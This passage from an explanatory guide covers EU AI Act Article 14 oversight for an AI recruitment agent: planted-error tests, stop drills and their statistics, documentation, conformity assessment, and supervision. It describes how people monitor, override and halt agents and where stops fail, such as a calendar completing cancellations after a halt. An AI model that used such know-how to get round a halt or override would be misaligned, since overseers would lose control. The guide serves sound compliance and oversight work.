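Some exercises should put the recruiter under pressure. For example, her manager might want the vacancy closed by five o'clock while the agent's shortlist leaves out an obviously qualified applicant. Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) summarises a chapter on Article 14 by Melanie Fink, which groups the Act's requirements around the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. A recruiter who sees the error but doesn't dare to delay closing the vacancy lacks authority, and improving the interface won't fix that.

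The company should record whether the recruiter changed the decision and whether every connected record was updated to match. For example, eight recruiters doing five exercises each might change the decision in 38 of 40 cases but leave all the records correct in only 33. The company should report 33 as the result, because cancelling a rejection is of little use to an applicant if another agent still lists her as unsuitable.

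Overturning the warehouse applicant's rejection, for instance, affected nine records. If each record is correct 99% of the time, independently of the others, all nine are correct in 0.99⁹ ≈ 91% of cases. Of 112 corrections a month, about ten would leave at least one record wrong. The company should also time the exercises. If approving takes one click and overriding takes four minutes, busy recruiters will probably override less often.

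### Stop drills

A stop can fail because the software doesn't halt properly or because nobody presses the button in time. The company should test these separately.

For the software, a drill might count as a success if the gateway blocks new actions within a second, the log accounts for every action in progress, no unfinished work can harm anyone, and the recruiter receives a list of cases that need attention. If 59 drills all succeed, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the success rate is at least 95%, because if the true rate were 95%, the chance of 59 successes in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 4.8%. With one failure, the company would need 93 drills in total to support the same claim.

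A stop function that fails one time in 20 is a poor emergency control. Showing with 95% confidence that it works at least 99% of the time takes 299 drills without a failure. A program can start and check the drills, which take about ten hours at two minutes each. If a drill fails and engineers repair the fault, the count should restart from zero, because the earlier drills tested different software.

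Testing each of the four levels of stop once at each of the agent's 15 steps takes 60 drills. But that is only 15 drills per level, and even if all 15 succeed, they support a success rate of only about 82% for that level. The drills must also cover moments when a stop is more likely to fail, so the company should add some in which the calendar is slow, the email service is down or a sub-agent is still working.

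To test the recruiters, the company can introduce a fault, such as interviews for the wrong vacancy, without warning during a normal shift in the test environment and time how long they take to halt the agent. If the agent handles two applications at a time, a five-minute delay allows 150 actions. If recruiters react in time in only 16 of 20 drills, the software's perfect test results don't make up for the other four. An automatic limit would probably help more than another training session.

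### Recording the evidence

The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists what the technical documentation must contain. These entries matter most for oversight:

| Annex IV | Required content | Evidence for the recruitment agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2(b) | Trade-offs made in order to comply | Why rejections wait two days, although applicants get their answers later |
| 2(e) | Assessment of the oversight measures needed | The list of actions, with the review each one needs and the reasons |
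| 2(g) | Test procedures, data and metrics, with signed and dated reports | The three tests, including failed attempts and the pass marks set beforehand |
| 3 | Capabilities, limitations and oversight measures | Error rates by type of document, the review screen and the levels of stop |
| 7 | Harmonised standards applied, or the solutions used instead | The company's own methods and the draft standards it consulted |
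| 9 | System for evaluating performance after release | The post-market monitoring plan |

AESIA's guide lists 32 documents that can help with this file. Most are manuals, requirements and descriptions of governance, and none is a report on how overseers performed. A company could write all 32 without showing that an overseer had caught a mistake, so it should give more attention to the signed test reports.

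Smaller companies can use a simplified form, but the agent still has to meet Article 14. According to ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), the Digital Omnibus extends the simplified form to companies with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover below €150 million.

The instructions for use should state the test results together with the conditions that produced them. For example, if they say that recruiters who spent three minutes on each application corrected about 70 of every 100 wrong recommendations, the employer can see that the figure may not hold at one minute each. The instructions can set a maximum of 20 reviews an hour and explain how to run a smaller planted-error test with the employer's own staff. They also need to explain how to override and stop the agent, and what training each requires.

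After release, the provider must actively and systematically collect data on whether the system still complies, according to the European Commission's *Article 72* page. For the recruitment agent, the monitoring plan could cover the blind review of ten applications a day, failed overrides, every use of the stop and the average review time. If that time falls from three minutes to 40 seconds, the 70% figure is probably out of date. The employer holds much of this data, so the sales contract should require the employer to share it.

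The Commission must publish guidance on the plan, including a template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the high-risk rules apply to hiring. A company that wants to release its agent on time should draft the plan before the guidance appears and adapt it afterwards. The plan should also explain how staff recognise and report serious incidents. The Commission published draft guidance on these incidents and a reporting template in September 2025.

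### Conformity assessment for hiring systems

The self-assessment that applies to hiring systems is called internal control. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies its quality management system, examines the technical documentation against the high-risk requirements, and checks its design and development process. The provider must do the underlying work beforehand. *EU AI Act conformity assessment* describes the assessment as the point where a company finds out whether it has done that work.

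An outside body must take part in assessing a biometric system if no harmonised standards or common specifications exist for it. A hiring system doesn't need an outside assessment even without such standards, so the company that profits from releasing the agent also judges whether it passes. The European Commission may change this procedure by delegated act, taking into account how well internal control prevents harm. Meanwhile, a company could hire an outside psychologist to design the planted-error test and keep the answers from the development team.

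### What a provider can rely on without a harmonised standard

If a provider follows a harmonised European standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. No standard yet gives this presumption for Article 14:

- **prEN 18229-1**, the draft European standard that covers human oversight, is only now finishing its public enquiry. *AI Agents Under EU Law* reports a target of late 2026 for completing the standards, with faster publication for six of the most delayed drafts. That leaves little time to deal with the comments.
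- **ISO/IEC 42105**, an international standard on human oversight, was still a committee draft when Langer and colleagues wrote in April 2025. Even a finished international standard gives no presumption under the Act by itself.
- **Spain's oversight guideline** is available now but isn't binding. The December 2025 version predates the Omnibus, and AESIA plans to revise it.
- **The Commission's guidelines on the high-risk requirements**, which the Act obliges it to produce, don't seem to have appeared even as a draft.

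Without a presumption of conformity, the company has to provide its own arguments and evidence to show compliance. It can use the text of the Act as its checklist, the draft standard and Spain's guideline as signs of good practice, and its own tests as evidence that the measures work. It should record which version of each document it used, because the final standard may differ from the draft.

Langer and colleagues observe that without testable standards, virtually any implementation could count as compliant, but an authority can also disagree that a given implementation complies. The finished standard may not remove this uncertainty for agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites a report in which The Future Society, a research organisation, expects that the technical standards will not fully address the risks from agents.

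### Supervision and penalties

National authorities and the European Commission share enforcement of the Act (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). The software company did not make the model behind its recruitment agent, so a member state's market surveillance authority supervises the agent.

Under the Digital Omnibus amendments, shown on the European Commission's *Article 75* page, the Commission's AI Office alone supervises a system if the same provider, or another company in its group, developed the underlying general-purpose model. Exceptions include AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, but not hiring. If OpenAI sold its own recruitment agent, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI and receive its reports of serious incidents. An unrelated employer using that agent would remain under its national authority. The AI Office also supervises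 AI systems that are part of very large online platforms, such as LinkedIn.

Two recruitment agents built on the same model could therefore have different regulators, who might disagree about what counts as effective oversight. *Article 75a* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets out the AI Office's powers, which include inspecting premises, questioning staff, and ordering a company to give access to its system and explain it. The Office can also recover its costs when it finds a breach.

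A national authority that can't get the information it needs about another company's model can ask the AI Office for help. The AI Office must then supply the information it considers relevant within 30 days. The authority could then know more about the model than the software company did when it released the agent, so the company has another reason to record what it asked the model provider and what it was told.

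Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99* shows that the fines for lacking a supplier agreement also apply to a provider that breaches its own duties, including the duty to meet Article 14. For a software company with a turnover of €2 million, the maximum is again €60,000. INNOQ's *Article 99* gives a separate limit for supplying false information of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, which would be €20,000 for this company. An order to withdraw the agent from the market would probably cost the company more than either fine.

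### Whether the limiting phrases excuse a missing capability

The release decision depends partly on the phrases "when technically feasible" in Article 14(3)(a) and "as appropriate and proportionate" in Article 14(4), which no court seems to have interpreted.

A provider could read both phrases as excusing it from an absolute duty. A legislature that wanted such a duty would have left them out, and EU law normally requires weighing the burden of a measure against its benefit. On this reading, if nobody knows how to make a particular agent halt safely, its provider complies by doing the best that current technology allows.

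On the stricter reading, the phrases affect only how the provider supplies a capability. "When technically feasible" applies only to built-in measures, so if the provider can't build a measure in, it must identify one the deployer can carry out. Neither phrase appears in Article 14(1), which requires that people can effectively oversee the system. If no measure of either kind achieves this, the system doesn't comply.

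The stricter reading fits "when technically feasible" better. "As appropriate and proportionate" is more flexible, because a capability can be pointless for some systems. A tool that only scores one CV when a recruiter clicks hardly needs four levels of stop. That is different from omitting a stop because it is difficult to build. Cost can reasonably influence the choice between two designs that work about equally well, but it would hardly justify leaving recruiters unable to stop an agent that rejects people and cancels interviews.

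Feasibility also depends on the provider's earlier design choices. Suppose the software company can't halt a run because it let the model provider run the whole loop, when it could have run the loop itself. A provider shouldn't be able to excuse a missing capability by choosing a design that rules it out, although a court might be more lenient if every available design had the same defect. The technical documentation should therefore explain which alternatives the company considered and why it rejected them.

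### When overseers take the blame

Even after careful testing, recruiters would miss about 48 errors a month, and the log would name the person who approved each one. An employer reading the log might conclude that the recruiters were careless, even though the test had predicted about that many misses from careful recruiters with three minutes per application.

Fink describes a similar problem in public authorities, where civil servants can be formally responsible for decisions made with AI but lack the understanding or time to influence them. According to Leiden University, she describes this as setting the human up for failure. She also warns against weakening other safeguards because a person is in the loop.

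This is a reason for the software company to put the expected miss rate in the instructions and to advise employers not to treat every missed error as misconduct. The log should record how many applications a recruiter had waiting and how long she had for each. She should still be held responsible for approving 200 recommendations in ten minutes if she had a whole day to review them, but not if her employer gave her only ten minutes.

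Fink thinks oversight works best when it has a clear goal and gives people a task they can do well. In her view, people aren't very good at checking the accuracy of a system's outputs, but they can listen to the people a decision affects. The recruitment agent's rejection email could therefore offer a second look by a recruiter who hasn't seen the case. If 5% of the 3,400 rejected applicants asked for one and each review took 12 minutes, the employer would need 34 hours a month. The approval gate would still be needed, because many wrongly rejected applicants won't ask for a second look.

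### When a test fails

If recruiters catch 42 of 60 errors and the pass mark is 75%, the company can first try to improve the oversight itself. It could redesign the review screen or double the review time, although the extra time would cost the employer another 200 hours a month. If that isn't enough or costs too much, the company has four options:

1. **Narrow the purpose.** Suppose nine of the 60 errors involved scanned documents, and recruiters caught only three of those but 39 of the other 51. The company could exclude scans from the agent's purpose and have recruiters handle them without it. The agent would make about 136 errors a month instead of 160, and recruiters would miss about 32 of them, which is below the limit of 40. Handling 200 scans by hand would add about 30 hours a month.
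2. **Remove autonomy.** If stop drills fail because the calendar completes cancellations after a halt, recruiters can cancel interviews themselves. If recruiters defer too much to recommendations, the agent could set out the evidence for each criterion without recommending anything, though a misleading selection of evidence could still influence them.
3. **Change the model.** A model with a 3% error rate would make 120 errors a month. If recruiters still caught 70%, they would miss 36. But they may find the new model's mistakes harder to spot, so the company has to repeat the oversight tests.
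4. **Do not release.** This is the right decision if no affordable version passes, or if the agent can't do its job without an action that nobody can stop safely.

The scans example also shows how easily a company could convince itself that it had passed. The company singled out scans after seeing the results, and 51 errors are too few to estimate the new rate precisely. It should test the narrower version on new applications. If those contained 60 errors, recruiters would have to catch at least 50 for the whole confidence interval to meet the new limit.

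Someone who doesn't depend on sales figures should make the final decision on release. The European Commission notes that a provider's quality management system should include an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. The company can use this framework to name the person who may refuse a release, and to require that person to sign the test reports before the first sale. Selling the agent to one friendly customer as a trial doesn't postpone the decision, because that sale already places the agent on the market.
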